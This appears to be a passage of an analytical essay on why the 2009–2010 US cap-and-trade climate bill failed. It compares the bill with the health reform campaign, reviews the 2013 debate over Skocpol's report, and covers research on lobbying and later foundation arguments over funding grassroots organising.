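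A former Atlantic official told Soskis that people had overstated the importance of the public option, and that the principles the groups had all signed held them together. Len Nichols, a health policy expert at George Mason University, pointed out that progressives could add a public option later, but only if a law was already in place. The simplest explanation is probably that the bill still contained most of what HCAN's members had joined for. It would extend insurance to more than 30 million people, and if it failed, the members would be left with the system they had been trying to change.

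Skocpol believes that without this pressure Congress "would surely have scurried away" from the final votes.

### How much difference HCAN made

The most favourable accounts come from people with a stake in the answer. In *Fighting for Our Health*, Richard Kirsch, HCAN's national campaign manager, says Representative Rob Andrews of New Jersey told him afterwards that Democratic leaders could never have won over the newer members without HCAN.

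Atlantic also commissioned an evaluation and published a redacted summary, Cramer and Novick's *Executive Summary of Findings and Lessons from the HCAN Campaign*. They drew on campaign documents and interviews with nearly 70 people, and judged HCAN against eight traits of successful advocacy. They concluded "with certainty" that it had been a major contributor, though they could not say how much it had contributed. Those traits can show that HCAN ran its campaign well, but not that the law would have failed without it.

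Skocpol reports some contrary evidence herself. She and the political scientist Lawrence Jacobs interviewed people in Washington who had worked on the health law, especially in the Senate, and "they all pooh-poohed HCAN's efforts". She thinks they failed to see how much they owed to pressure in the districts. She may be right, since a Senate aide wouldn't necessarily know who had been calling a first-term representative in Ohio. But Soskis also heard consistently that HCAN had much more influence in the House than in the Senate.

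Members of Congress are unreliable sources on whether pressure changed their votes, because they don't like to admit that it did and have reason to flatter groups whose help they will want again. Betsy Markey, a Colorado Democrat, voted against the House bill in November 2009 and for the final law in March 2010. Kirsch says that constituents organised by an HCAN affiliate were crucial in overcoming her doubts about the cost. Her press secretary at the time told Soskis that HCAN had very little to do with it. He said HCAN had been active in her district for most of 2009, but she changed her position only after the Senate had dealt with her main objections.

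The offices' behavior during the campaign is better evidence than their later statements. According to Stier, the staff of Kathy Dahlkemper, a moderate Pennsylvania Democrat, "would call all the time" to warn that opponents' calls were outnumbering supporters', so that HCAN could generate more supportive calls. Senator Bob Casey's staff exchanged polling and research with HCAN. Busy offices would be unlikely to ask for help they thought was useless. Two congressional aides told Soskis that HCAN and other groups had helped to keep comprehensive reform alive after Brown's victory.

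But HCAN was one of many groups campaigning on health reform. It generated 873,000 calls to Congress, while Obama's grassroots organisation made 1.5 million. AARP, the association of older Americans, generated nearly 1.3 million emails and faxes. An officer at another foundation told Soskis that Atlantic's claims for HCAN had caused much "eye-rolling" among funders who had worked on health reform for a decade or more. Even Feeney, whose fortune had paid for the grant, questioned in July 2010 whether anyone could tell if Atlantic had made a real difference.

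The evidence suggests that HCAN made it easier for some wavering House Democrats to vote yes. In Pennsylvania it tried to persuade six moderates, and four voted for the final law, but nobody knows how many would have done so without it. Stier once proposed testing HCAN's effect using its weekly reports, which recorded how many people it had mobilised and how many office visits it had arranged in each district. A researcher could compare those numbers with each member's vote, allowing for the district's politics, the member's record and the opposition's spending. The study was never carried out, though a comparison across many districts would reveal much more about the effect of organising than a comparison between two laws.

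### Two bills with very different odds

Skocpol does not hide the differences between health reform and the carbon cap, but they are large:

| | Health reform | Carbon cap |
|---|---|---|
| Standing among Democrats | A goal of the party for decades | Opposed by many from coal and oil states |
| Republican votes needed in the Senate before Brown's win | None | Some |
| Progress by January 2010 | Passed by both chambers | Passed by the House only |
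| Chance to finish with a simple majority | Yes, through reconciliation | Practically none after April 2009 |
| Benefit to a typical supporter | Insurance they could afford and keep | A safer climate, and perhaps a green job |

Any one of the first four could explain why one bill passed and the other didn't, even if HCAN had never existed. Two cases are too few to tell how much each mattered.

The third row weakens the comparison most. HCAN's best-documented contribution came after the Senate had passed its bill with 60 votes, when the main task was to keep the support of House Democrats. The climate bill died in the Senate for lack of 60 votes. An organisation like HCAN would therefore have had to succeed in the chamber where HCAN was weaker, and probably to win over some Republicans as well. The health law passed without any Republican votes in the Senate, so HCAN never had to win any.

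The campaigners were partly responsible for some of the differences. According to Eric Pooley's account in Bartosiewicz and Miley, Harry Reid told two leaders of the insider campaign, Fred Krupp of EDF and Jim Rogers of Duke Energy, in March 2009 that he might try to pass the climate bill through reconciliation, and they talked him out of it. Democrats later used the same procedure to rescue health reform. Krupp and Rogers's advice may not have mattered much, since 26 Democrats voted against using reconciliation for cap and trade a few weeks later.

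The benefits each campaign could point to were also partly its own choice. HCAN found people like Marcelas Owens, an eleven-year-old from Washington state whose mother had lost her job and her insurance and then died of a lung disease. Politicians repeated his story, and he stood beside Obama when the president signed the law. Skocpol concedes that such stories are harder to find for a carbon cap, but the climate campaign could have supported a bill that paid people dividends. HCAN also had an obvious opponent in the insurance companies, whereas USCAP had invited the equivalent companies to help write the plan.

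The health campaign also had a strong inside operation. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a large health funder, had been funding research on coverage long before HCAN existed. In November 2008 Max Baucus, who chaired the Senate Finance Committee, published a plan whose footnotes cite many studies by that foundation and others. He later called it the blueprint for almost all the health measures in the bills. So the health law is at most evidence for an inside-outside strategy. It doesn't suggest that donors could have funded organisers without also funding experts.

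Jonathan Oberlander, a health policy scholar at the University of North Carolina, is doubtful even about the research. He told Soskis that the size of the Democratic majority mattered more than the number of reports, and that the House elected in 2010 would never have passed the law. The same objection applies to organising.

Comparing Obama's health reform with Clinton's is somewhat fairer. Clinton's plan failed in 1994 without much of a grassroots campaign behind it, and Obama's passed with one. The two plans offered similar benefits and faced many similar opponents. But by 2009 Democrats had also agreed on a basic design and had far more research to draw on, and spending by the two sides was less lopsided. Soskis treats the comparison only as supporting evidence, which seems right.

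### 1Sky's refusal

The closest climate equivalent to HCAN was the grassroots coalition 1Sky, though its budget of $5 million over about three years was about a tenth of HCAN's. The Energy Foundation made one grant to 1Sky, for planning educational campaigns and analysing how far emissions could fall.

1Sky did have one substantial backer, the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, which pledged it $1 million in December 2007, according to an annual report quoted by The Art of Annihilation, a blog hostile to the group. (The Rockefeller Family Fund, which commissioned Bartosiewicz and Miley's report, is a separate foundation.) The pledge would account for about a fifth of 1Sky's revenue. The large funders of the cap-and-trade campaign had therefore left others to fund 1Sky, and they had little claim to its support when they needed it.

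In April 2010, while John Kerry, Lindsey Graham and Joe Lieberman were still writing their bill, 1Sky and its allies declared the EPA's authority under the Clean Air Act non-negotiable (Mother Jones 2010). Activists feared that without it, old coal plants would keep polluting while the law covered only new ones. 1Sky's co-founder Betsy Taylor told Bartosiewicz and Miley that this was "our line in the sand," and 1Sky opposed the May draft because it removed much of that authority.

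Grist reported that two hundred smaller groups also condemned the bill in a joint letter. A separate coalition of fifteen faith, social justice and environmental groups opposed it too, objecting to its reliance on offshore drilling, among other things, according to Public Citizen's *New Green Coalition Blasts Climate Bill*. Even if 1Sky had had more money and its own members had been willing, it would have had trouble persuading all of these groups to support the bill.

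HCAN accepted the loss of its favourite provision, the public option, but 1Sky would not accept the loss of the EPA's authority. The public option was only a proposal, so losing it left HCAN's members no worse off than before. Because the EPA already had its authority, 1Sky's members could still hope for strict federal rules if the climate bill failed. That fallback was less secure than it looked. By April 2011, when Grist's *350.org and 1Sky merge into one mass climate movement* (2011) announced that 1Sky was joining a larger climate network, Republicans in Congress were trying to take away the EPA's authority without offering a cap in return.

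1Sky also had no say in the compromise. Taylor said the large environmental groups negotiated on Capitol Hill while begging the grassroots to act as "good soldiers". HCAN's members had worked out their principles together before there was a bill, and its national staff met with House staff every week or two during the campaign. People are more likely to defend a disappointing compromise if they helped make it, or at least saw why it was necessary. This supports Skocpol's advice that organisers and negotiators should agree on their goal at the start.

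It might not have been enough for the climate bill. According to *Green groups fight to keep EPA's power over emissions*, Lieberman had said that the bill needed to strip the EPA of its power over emissions in order to win over moderate Democrats and Republicans. Dropping the public option from the health bill had gained moderates without losing HCAN, but the climate provision meant to attract the last few senators drove the organisers away. A foundation that wanted to give 1Sky $27 million in 2008 would have needed to ask 1Sky's members whether they could ever support a bill with that provision. If they couldn't, the foundation would have needed to find out whether 60 senators would vote for a bill without it.

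## The dispute over what killed the bill

Skocpol's report set off an argument in January 2013 among people who had run, covered or opposed the cap-and-trade campaign. Grist, an environmental news site, published replies from Joe Romm, Eric Pooley, Bill McKibben, Mark Hertsgaard and Mike Tidwell, and three essays by its writer David Roberts.

Several participants in the dispute had something at stake. Pooley had become a senior vice president at EDF, and Tidwell had promoted cap and dividend since 2008. Skocpol had observed that after a defeat people tend to blame each other and decide that the approach they always favoured was right. Roberts quoted this approvingly in Grist and added that Skocpol was as open to the temptation as anyone.

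### The recession and the price of energy

Environmental leaders in Washington gave Skocpol two explanations, which she considers contradictory. If the financial crisis had made a carbon cap impossible, they should not have launched the campaign in 2009. If the bill could have passed with more help from Obama, the crisis had not made it impossible. (The two are compatible if the recession only made the bill harder to pass, which is the more sensible version.)

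The MIT political scientist Judith Layzer wrote the chapter *Cold Front: How the Recession Stalled Obama's Clean Energy Agenda* for a research project that Skocpol helped run. Skocpol draws on its findings but rejects the idea that the economy killed the bill. She accepts that after late 2008 most Americans put jobs first and the environment became a lower priority. But health care also became a lower priority, and polls in 2009 and 2010 showed people growing warier of both bills. The House still passed a carbon cap during the slump, and Congress finished the health law nine months later.

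A recession does not stop every large reform, but this one may have hurt the cap-and-trade bill more than the health care bill. People afraid of losing their jobs have a new reason to want affordable insurance and to dread higher electricity bills. The carbon cap was also further from 60 votes to begin with, so it could less easily withstand a loss of support. But public concern about the climate had peaked in mid-2007, more than a year before the crash, so the recession can't explain the start of the decline.

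Some writers put more weight on the policy's cost. The Daily Beast's *Why Did Cap and Trade Fail* cites Pew polls in which belief in human-caused warming fell in 2009 even among staunch Democrats. That decline fits poorly with the account of Skocpol, who largely blames conservative media and politicians. The article also quotes the writer Reihan Salam, who argued that few people had cared about climate change until it threatened to raise their energy prices.

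Carbon Tax Center's *Cap-and-trade post-mortems overlook fatal flaw of hide-the-price* (2013) blames the bill's failure on the attempt to hide the carbon price inside a complicated scheme. The group, which campaigns for a carbon tax, also accuses Skocpol of inconsistency for wanting a policy that ordinary people can understand while dismissing the idea of passing a carbon tax as part of a wider tax reform. She was objecting to the method, because she expected a tax agreed that way to look like one more corrupt insider deal.

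### Obama's priorities

Environmentalists blamed Obama more often and more passionately than they blamed the economy. Dan Lashof of the NRDC blamed him within days of Reid's announcement in July 2010, complaining that the movement had been too "patient" with the White House.

Romm made the longest list of charges in Grist. He said Obama took up health care first, although the climate bill was already moving, and then let the health bill drag on for a year while the public turned against large reforms. Obama never gave a major national speech on climate change, and he discouraged his officials from discussing it. In Romm's account, he also failed to convince Democratic senators that a vote was certain, so moderates felt free to criticize the bill in public, and Republicans who might have supported it saw a large risk in backing a bill that its own side expected to fail.

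Even so, Romm gave Obama only a small share of the blame. He assigned 60 percent to the bill's opponents, 30 percent to the media, 5 percent to timid centrists, and the remaining 5 percent to Obama, the environmental groups and everyone else on the bill's side. He and Skocpol disagreed mostly about how to divide that remaining 5 percent.

Skocpol had heard the same complaints about Obama from health reformers, including the ones who won. By her account, the White House handled both bills the same way, keeping Obama out of the bargaining until a majority was almost in place and then sending him to collect the last votes. He did this for the House climate bill months before he did it for health care, and an aide to Edward Markey told Pooley that the bill would not have passed without the White House. The Senate bill never got close enough to passing for Obama to do the same there. Skocpol therefore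 thinks Rahm Emanuel was being realistic when he told environmentalists to get him some Republicans, and she doubts that Obama could have persuaded senators whom Fred Krupp could not.

Romm found it absurd to rate the head of a medium-sized environmental group as more persuasive than the president. Presidents usually are more persuasive, but few Republican senators in 2010 had anything to gain from being seen to help Obama. Health care had little to do with John McCain's retreat. According to The New Republic's *Who Killed Cap And Trade?*, he was already edging away from cap-and-trade by the end of February 2009, less than six weeks after Obama took office, because of a possible primary challenge.

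Romm's argument is stronger when he turns to Skocpol's own evidence. In the data from Robert Brulle and his colleagues, politicians moved public concern in both directions, and Democrats raised it when they spoke about global warming. Obama's reticence therefore probably kept public concern lower than it would otherwise have been. It is less clear that a few more points of concern would have changed any senator's vote. Roberts, who thought that Congress made the important decisions, called Obama "a sideshow".

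Taking up health care first probably hurt the climate bill too. The Senate worked on health care until Christmas Eve 2009, and the Republican Scott Brown won his seat less than four weeks later, so the climate bill never reached the floor while Democrats and their allies held 60 seats. But those 60 senators would never all have voted for a carbon cap.

### Fifty-one votes

Romm thinks the biggest blunder was leaving the climate bill open to a filibuster. Under reconciliation, it could have passed with 51 votes, or with 50 and the vice president's tie-breaking vote, and he believes a serious bill would have passed that way. Many Senate staff told Bartosiewicz and Miley that without reconciliation the bill was doomed from the start.

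When Harry Reid suggested reconciliation to Krupp and Jim Rogers of Duke Energy in March 2009, Rogers was alarmed. According to Pooley's book, which Romm quotes, the 60-vote threshold was his insurance that the bill would meet his specifications. The White House wanted to keep reconciliation available for health care, but Emanuel said using it for the cap would be "a bridge too far".

Two months after her report came out, Skocpol replied in Grist that Romm's 51 votes were a "fantasy". An insider had written to her about the Senate's vote of 1 April 2009 on an amendment by Mike Johanns, a Nebraska Republican, to prohibit the use of reconciliation for cap and trade. ProPublica's *Senate Vote 126* gives the split:

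| | For the ban | Against the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 41 | 0 |
| Democrats | 26 | 29 |
| Independents | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 67 | 31 |

One Democrat did not vote, and one seat was vacant. If the absent Democrat had joined the 31, supporters of reconciliation would still have been 18 short of the 50 they needed.

But the roll call is a poor guide to support for the cap itself. Jeff Bingaman, who had worked for a national cap since 2004, voted for the ban. So did Maria Cantwell of Washington, who introduced her own carbon cap that December. (ProPublica lists no Washington senator among the 31 opponents, and the only absentee was from Massachusetts.) Some Democrats objected to the procedure on principle. Kent Conrad, who chaired the Senate's budget committee, said it was unsuitable for writing major legislation. Grist reported that night that a counter-proposal from Barbara Boxer and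 Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island, which would have made the ban ineffective, lost by 42 votes to 56.

The ban was not permanent either. Klein (2009), in *Great Amendment Hunt*, expected it to survive in the final budget agreement, but Talking Points Memo's *No Reconciliation for Climate Change Legislation* pointed out that it applied only to that budget resolution. Romm could reply that a determined president would have tried again a year later. But Romm would then have to explain why Democrats who avoided the procedure in April 2009, when Obama was popular, would accept it in an election year.

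Skocpol argues that many Democrats, especially from the Midwest, like the 60-vote rule because it protects them from having to choose between their party and their local industries. They can support reform in public while privately asking Reid to leave the rule alone. If she is right, some of Romm's 51 votes might have disappeared once they could decide the outcome.

The story of Reid's meeting is also hard to reconcile with Romm's defense of the decision to win over the electric utilities, because the head of a utility helped talk Reid out of the procedure that Romm thinks would have saved the bill.

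### Pooley's defence of the plan

Pooley agrees with Skocpol that the campaign failed to foresee the Tea Party and had no good response to it, but he thinks she has blamed the part of the campaign that worked best. In Grist's *Why the climate bill failed*, he concludes that "the real problem was execution, not strategy." He credits USCAP with breaking big business's effective veto over climate laws and with getting the bill through the House. USCAP was only meant to be one part of an inside-outside strategy. The campaign also sought allies among unions, religious groups and veterans, but none of these alliances became as strong as USCAP, and many environmental groups with real local networks stayed out because the bill didn't excite them.

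He gives two reasons why the campaign did not build a movement first. One is that the opening created by the 2008 election would not last long enough to build one. The other is that he had travelled around the states and watched activists work hard with limited success, which convinced him that conditions weren't ripe for organising on climate change.

The second reason undermines his conclusion. If organisers could not have succeeded in 2009, the outside half of the plan would have failed even if it had been better executed, so a strategy that needed both halves was a bad one.

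People who worked in the states doubted that the campaign had seriously tried to build support outside Washington. Tidwell, who founded the Chesapeake Climate Action Network, writes in Grist's *Harvard professor has it right* that several national funding programmes were nominally meant to do this but explicitly excluded many state groups like his, even though his two states, Virginia and Maryland, had several swing votes in Congress. HuffPost's *Climate Legislation Redux*, written from the view of Republican states, complains that the campaign left it to a 22-year-old with an out-of-state phone number to sell a finished package to people who were afraid for their jobs. Both writers describe choices about whom to fund and consult, which are matters of strategy more than execution.

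Pooley had compared the campaign to a football team that has a sound game plan but loses because it plays badly. Skocpol replied in the magazine Foreign Policy, and again in Grist, that the plan itself was at fault and that a few late mistakes did not explain the defeat. She worries that campaigners who remember 2010 as a near miss will change too little before the next attempt.

Pooley also accuses her of hindsight bias, and he is right about the Tea Party. Legal Planet's *The Death of Climate Legislation Revisited* (2013) notes that political analysts failed to predict it. Roberts recalls a widespread feeling in 2006 and 2007, at least on the centre-left, that an era of hard-right politics was ending. The charge is weaker against her point about Republican voting records, because the environmental groups' own scorecards had shown Republicans' scores falling for years.

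### If the Senate had needed only a majority

Roberts accepts most of Skocpol's diagnosis, including her view that the radicalisation of the Republican Party is the main explanation. But he adds that the bill would have passed without the filibuster, or if the recession had come at another time, and that everyone would then have praised USCAP's strategy. In his third essay for Grist, he calls abuse of the filibuster the simplest and most direct cause of the defeat. He had made a similar argument in Grist's *Filibuster is giving progressives unwarranted self-esteem issues* (July 2010), which described how the rule leads progressives to doubt themselves after defeats like this one.

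In the spring of 2010 Democrats and their allies held 59 seats. If ten of them had refused to vote for a cap, as ten Democrats did in 2003, supporters would have had 49 votes. They would have needed eleven Republicans to pass the bill under the 60-vote rule, but only one to pass it with a simple majority, because the vice president could have broken a 50–50 tie. Susan Collins, who had sponsored a cap of her own, might have been that one. Nobody knows how many Democrats would have refused, and Skocpol's point about senators who shelter behind the rule suggests that more would have done so if a majority had been enough.

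*Of Stasis and Movements*, a Yale study that Romm quotes, says the filibuster can be seen as a basic condition under which the campaign operated or as the most important single cause of its failure. Donors deciding what to fund in 2007 or 2008 had to treat it as a condition. They could not assume that the rule would go away, so a strategy that could work only without it was wrong for that Senate.

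Roberts wanted environmental donors to work on changing the rule itself. He cites the experience of Matt Lewis, the former communications director of ClimateWorks, with some philanthropists. They laughed when he tried to tell them that winning over the public would not be enough because public opinion no longer had much effect on what Congress passed. Skocpol also wants the threshold removed or weakened, but she thinks reluctant Democrats will agree only under pressure from citizens in their own states.

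Roberts disagrees with her most about the remedy. HCAN never had to win over Republicans, but he writes in his second essay for Grist that a climate movement would have to persuade either coal-state senators to vote for a carbon cap or Republicans to risk a primary challenge. He thinks that would take something far larger than HCAN. He had argued in Mother Jones' *Is Cap and Trade To Blame* that such a movement would need to pose a credible electoral threat in states like Nebraska and West Virginia. *Giant Green Steps*, published in In These Times, also doubts that a more energetic movement could have overcome the filibuster.

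*The future of climate politics (Pt. 1)* (2013), a post on the legal scholars' blog Legal Planet, also addresses why hostile Republicans would give in to a movement of left-leaning environmentalists. It draws on the immigration debate for an answer. Many Republicans believed that they had lost the 2012 election partly because of Latino voters, which gave them a reason to reconsider their position on immigration. The precedent turned out to be discouraging, because the Senate passed an immigration bill in June 2013 but the House never voted on it.

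### A movement that did not exist

Bill McKibben, a writer and co-founder of the climate network 350.org, largely agrees with Skocpol but is kinder to the insiders. He writes in Grist's *Beyond baby steps* that their approach was "worth a try", since most environmental gains after the 1970s had come from such lobbying. But he argues that fossil fuel companies had far more to lose than utilities had in the fight over acid rain, and that the environmental groups' lobbyists could neither reward nor hurt senators. He says the outcome "might have been different" with a real movement behind the lobbyists.

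McKibben also raises the problem of delay, which Skocpol's comparison with health care leaves out. A partial health law still helps the people it covers, and Congress can extend it later. But he argues that after so much delay, a small carbon price no longer achieves much. A movement would then have to win a strong law, which is harder to pass than the weak one that failed.

Tidwell offers the only field evidence for Skocpol's preferred policy. His group began promoting cap and dividend in Virginia and Maryland in the autumn of 2008, through email alerts, videos and community meetings. In a decade of organising, he had seen people strongly oppose many things but strongly support only two, offshore wind and cap and dividend. Even a moderate cap-and-trade bill, by contrast, drew many claims for compensation, and by the end Campbell Soup wanted free allowances because it uses tin cans. Chris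 Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat in the House leadership, introduced a cap-and-dividend bill on 1 April 2009.

This evidence is encouraging but thin, because Tidwell started with people who already supported a climate group, and he wanted the idea to succeed. Roberts cites the little opinion research there was, which suggested that people didn't trust the government to send the cheques and would rather it spent the money on clean energy. Both findings may be right, because people who spend an evening discussing a policy can come to like it more than people who hear about it from a pollster. If so, cap and dividend can't be relied on to produce the organisers it needs to become popular.

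### What lobbying did to the odds

The 2013 replies relied mostly on interviews, polls and experience. In *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy*, Meng and Rode (2019) tried to measure one cause, lobbying, directly. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying over the House bill, about 14 percent of all lobbying expenditure in 2009 and 2010, according to Meng's *Political lobbying and climate policy*.

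The two economists first had to work out which companies expected to gain or lose from the bill. Companies' own statements are unreliable, so the economists used a prediction market, in which people bet on whether the bill would become law. The price of a bet shows how likely bettors think passage is. If an oil company's shares fall by 1 percent relative to other shares when that likelihood rises by 10 percentage points, investors seem to expect that the law, once certain, would cost the company about 10 percent of its value.

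Meng and Rode made similar estimates for listed companies and compared them with each company's lobbying spending. The expected losers included Marathon Oil, Ford, Boeing and Walmart, and the expected winners included General Electric and PG&E (Gabbatiss 2019, *Lobbying against key US climate regulation ‘cost society $60bn’, study finds*). The two sides spent comparable sums. The economists then fitted the figures to a model in which companies compete to raise or lower a bill's chances, and found that the expected losers' lobbying was more effective.

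Lobbying reduced the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points, from 55 to 42 percent, according to a study covered in Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*. An earlier estimate had put the climate damage from the bill's failure at $467 billion. The study takes 13 percent of that, roughly $60 billion, as the expected social cost of the lobbying.

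The estimate depends on the model being right and on bettors' beliefs matching the real probabilities, and bettors may have misjudged Republican senators just as USCAP did. It also measures only corporate lobbying, so it doesn't show how much the Tea Party or the missing grassroots campaign mattered. Still, a fall of 13 points is too small for lobbying to be the whole explanation, and Meng also mentions the loss of the sixtieth seat, Obama's choice of health care and the Tea Party.

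The study has mixed implications for the argument over USCAP. If companies that expect to lose lobby better than those that expect to gain, then recruiting General Electric and PG&E brought less influence than the coalition hoped. But Meng and Rode also find that a bill has a better chance if it gives free allowances to the right opponents. That supports USCAP's basic method and counts against cap and dividend, which sells every permit. The House bill may have given too little to some of its most dangerous opponents. It had lost the support of ConocoPhillips, for example, because refiners received a small share of the allowances.

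*Corporate Climate Lobbying* (2024) cites Gao and Huang's finding that members of Congress who receive large contributions from carbon-emitting companies are more likely to vote against climate action. Companies also give to politicians who already agree with them, so the pattern does not show how many votes the money changed.

### Two claims that need different evidence

It is one thing to claim that the insider plan could not have won, and another to claim that a grassroots plan would have.

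The first claim, that the plan could not have worked, is too strong. The plan did win in the House, where a majority was enough, and people with money at stake gave the bill a substantial chance of becoming law. The same plan might also have done better in another year, without the recession or with different priorities from Obama. But neither factor explains why the plan lacked the ten or so Republican senators it may have needed, and the vote of April 2009 had ruled out the most obvious way to pass the bill without them. The plan seems to have been a long shot from the start and to have had almost no chance by the spring of 2010.

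None of this evidence supports the second claim, and some of it is evidence against it. If Republican senators were too afraid of their own primary voters to bargain with chief executives, they had little reason to listen to environmentalists who would never vote in those primaries. In the health campaign, organisers steadied Democrats who already leaned towards a bill. Tidwell's meetings show that a simpler policy can enthuse people willing to come and hear about it. Skocpol herself does not say that a movement could have passed a carbon cap in 2009 or 2010, and McKibben says only that it might have.

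Better evidence would come from comparing senators from similar states, where some states had years of local organising on climate change and others had none. But the campaign put so little into lasting local groups before 2009 that there was hardly anything to compare.

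## Foundations argue over where the money should go, 2011–2026

Foundations still had grants to make, even without agreement on why the climate bill had failed. From 2011 onwards, several writers told them to change what they funded, each favoring a different kind of group.

Nisbet (2011) made the first proposal in *Climate Shift*, published in April 2011, almost two years before Skocpol's report. He argued that environmental groups had nearly caught up with their opponents financially. He wanted them to work with a second network of universities, companies and think tanks, which favoured public spending on new energy technology. As Skocpol reads him, he also wanted donors to divide their money more evenly between the two networks. Nisbet was then a communication scholar at American University, and the Nathan Cummings Foundation had given him $100,000 for the project through its Ecological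 Innovation programme.

### How Nisbet counted the money

Nisbet compared the national environmental groups with the conservative think tanks, advocacy groups and industry associations that opposed cap and trade. His comparison of lobbying also included the companies on each side.

| In 2009 | Environmental groups | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.7 billion | $907 million |
| Spending on all programmes | $1.4 billion | $787 million |
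| Estimated spending on climate and energy | $394 million | $259 million |
| Share of that estimate free of lobbying limits | 19% | about two-thirds |
| Lobbying on all issues, allied companies included | $229 million | $272 million |

He concluded that cap and trade may have been the "best-financed political cause in American history". But by his own figures, the environmental groups had about $75 million for climate and energy that they could spend without limit on lobbying, while their opponents had about $173 million.

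The lobbying total drew the most criticism. Environmental groups spent only $12.8 million of the $229 million. The rest was everything that USCAP's corporate members ($152.7 million) and other companies and organisations that supported the bill ($64.1 million) spent on lobbying, on any issue. Nisbet did warn that the totals showed each side's capacity for influence, not its spending on the bill. That warning doesn't help much, because BP and ConocoPhillips were never going to use their whole capacity on a bill they both later abandoned.

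Robert Brulle, the sociologist whose work on public opinion Skocpol used, was one of Nisbet's paid reviewers. He took his name off the report and returned the fee, according to Grist's *A leading expert withdraws his name from Climate Shift report* (2011). Brulle said Nisbet's data contradicted the claim that environmentalists had closed the gap.

The $394 million figure was also largely guesswork. Nisbet assumed that 10 percent of the big conservation organisations' spending went on climate and energy, or about $22 million for the World Wildlife Fund. Thomas Webler of the Social and Environmental Research Institute checked this against the group's tax return and found that, after its field programmes and its work on wildlife products, only about $20 million remained for all of its public education.

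Joe Romm published Webler's check in Grist's *Opponents of climate bill far outspent environmentalists* (2011), along with an analysis by the Center for Responsive Politics, which tracks money in politics. The center found that the oil and gas industry had outspent environmental groups on lobbying in 2009 by nearly eight to one, $175 million to $22.4 million. Romm called this the most plausible estimate available, but it counts the industry's lobbying on every issue, which he had criticised Nisbet for doing. It also leaves out the companies that expected to gain from the bill, which by Meng and Rode's count spent about as much as the expected losers. The imbalance is clearer in election spending, where Nisbet himself put opponents ahead by $73 million to $7.2 million in 2010.

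Another reviewer, Roger Pielke Jr., defended the report. Pielke (2011) described the climate fight as one between two Goliaths, not David and Goliath. Skocpol, taking a middle position, thought the opponents had far more money but that the cap-and-trade campaign was probably better funded than the campaign for any earlier environmental bill. She therefore thought it was more useful to ask how the campaign had spent its money. This seems right, and it suggests that giving the same groups more money for the same plan would not have been enough.

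Nisbet's recommendation doesn't follow from his count, though. If green groups had matched their opponents and still lost, that would suggest money wasn't their main problem, but it wouldn't show that Congress was any readier to pay for energy research.

### A fixed share for the grassroots

In February 2012 the National Committee for Responsive Philanthropy, which presses foundations to give more to marginalised communities, published a very different proposal. Hansen, in *Cultivating the Grassroots*, asked environmental funders to meet two minimums:

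- At least 20 percent of their grant money should benefit marginalised communities, such as poor or minority neighbourhoods.
- At least 25 percent should pay for grassroots advocacy, organising and civic engagement, led by the people whom pollution and climate change affect most.

Sarah Hansen had run the Environmental Grantmakers Association for eight years, so she knew the funders she was criticising. Her data covered 701 large foundations that together gave an average of $1.6 billion a year to environmental causes between 2007 and 2009. Only 15 percent of the money went to grants meant to benefit marginalised groups, and 11 percent to grants for "social justice". Of the 701 foundations, 82 met the minimum for grants to benefit marginalised groups and 28 met the minimum for social justice grants. The foundations most committed to the environment did worse than the rest.

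Her best-known statistic is that groups with budgets above $5 million made up 2 percent of environmental charities in 2009 but took in half of all contributions and grants. This is less striking than it sounds, because 2 percent of the nearly 29,000 such charities is still almost 600 groups, and the total includes gifts from individuals.

The 11 percent figure is more relevant, but it is only a rough measure of organising because it covers work for structural change on behalf of the worst-off. It would probably exclude a chapter in a well-off Ohio suburb that visited its senator's office every month, though many such chapters could have helped the climate bill. Hansen also cites a survey in which nearly three-quarters of grantmakers' climate money went to "advocacy, organizing and public policy-related strategies". That category doesn't isolate organising either, since it is broad enough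 to include policy work in Washington.

Hansen's main evidence is a set of local victories. By her account, local groups helped block more than 150 proposed coal plants in over 30 states. In Los Angeles, the Liberty Hill Foundation funded an alliance to organise residents, churches and unionised workers around the port. The campaign won a programme to clean up diesel trucks, and the port reported that cancer-causing diesel emissions fell by 70 percent from their 2007 level. These are real achievements, but they depended on decisions by city councils, state agencies and port authorities rather than on 60 votes in the Senate.

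Skocpol criticised both proposals. She thought Nisbet and Hansen were trying to attract money to groups they already favoured, and that neither asked whether a legal limit on carbon was worth fighting for or how their groups would help to pass one. She complained that Hansen's quota would support small groups "pretty much regardless of their relevance to any realistic policy agenda".

The complaint is a little unfair to Hansen, who did discuss politics. She argued that organisers would have discovered early that people living near power plants distrusted emissions trading, and noted that minority voters were growing in number and lived in politically important regions such as the South and the Rust Belt. But this argument is about elections over the coming decades, and it doesn't show how a Republican senator who fears a primary would come to vote for a carbon cap.

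### Why organising was hard to fund

Some of the obstacles were practical. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Support Grass-Roots Environmentalists* (2006), the journalist Mark Dowie wrote that many foundations would rather write one large cheque to a famous organisation than ten small ones to groups they barely knew and would have to watch more closely. Few of the staff who designed grant programmes had ever worked with local groups. Hansen adds that boards wanted a big impact, and that the urgency of climate change made national policy look like the fastest route.

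Short grants were another problem. Dowie said many foundations stopped their support after three years, and he proposed commitments of up to 20 years. David Roberts, who reviewed Hansen's report for Grist, described grantees who had to write endless progress reports and ask for money again every year or two. He wrote that conservative donors had been more patient and attached fewer conditions.

The results of organising were also hard to measure. Suppose a foundation pays an economist to model the allowance market and an organiser to build a chapter in Ohio. A year later, the economist has delivered a report. The organiser may have forty members and three trained leaders, but no senator has changed position, and there may be no bill to test the chapter on for another six years. Nonprofit Quarterly (2012) observed that slow movement building makes funders uncomfortable if they are used to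 monitoring benchmarks.

A foundation can instead count things that happen sooner, such as meetings and telephone calls, but groups then tend to focus on raising those counts. HCAN's Pennsylvania director had complained of this. A better way is to judge a group over several years by whether its members stay, recruit others and take on work themselves, which requires staff who know the group well.

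Hansen suggested that large foundations could give through community foundations that already had such staff. The large foundations would then not have to write hundreds of small cheques, but an intermediary would choose the grantees, which was one of the objections to ClimateWorks.

### The case for spreading bets

In his 2018 article, Nisbet attributes another 2011 criticism to Teles and Schmitt and to Kimball and Kopell, who argued that foundations had underestimated how complicated the systems they wanted to change were. A funder that designs one solution in detail and pays for only a few paths to it has to be right about many things at once. They recommended "spread betting", in which a funder supports a wider range of strategies and organisations and leaves more of the planning to those organisations.

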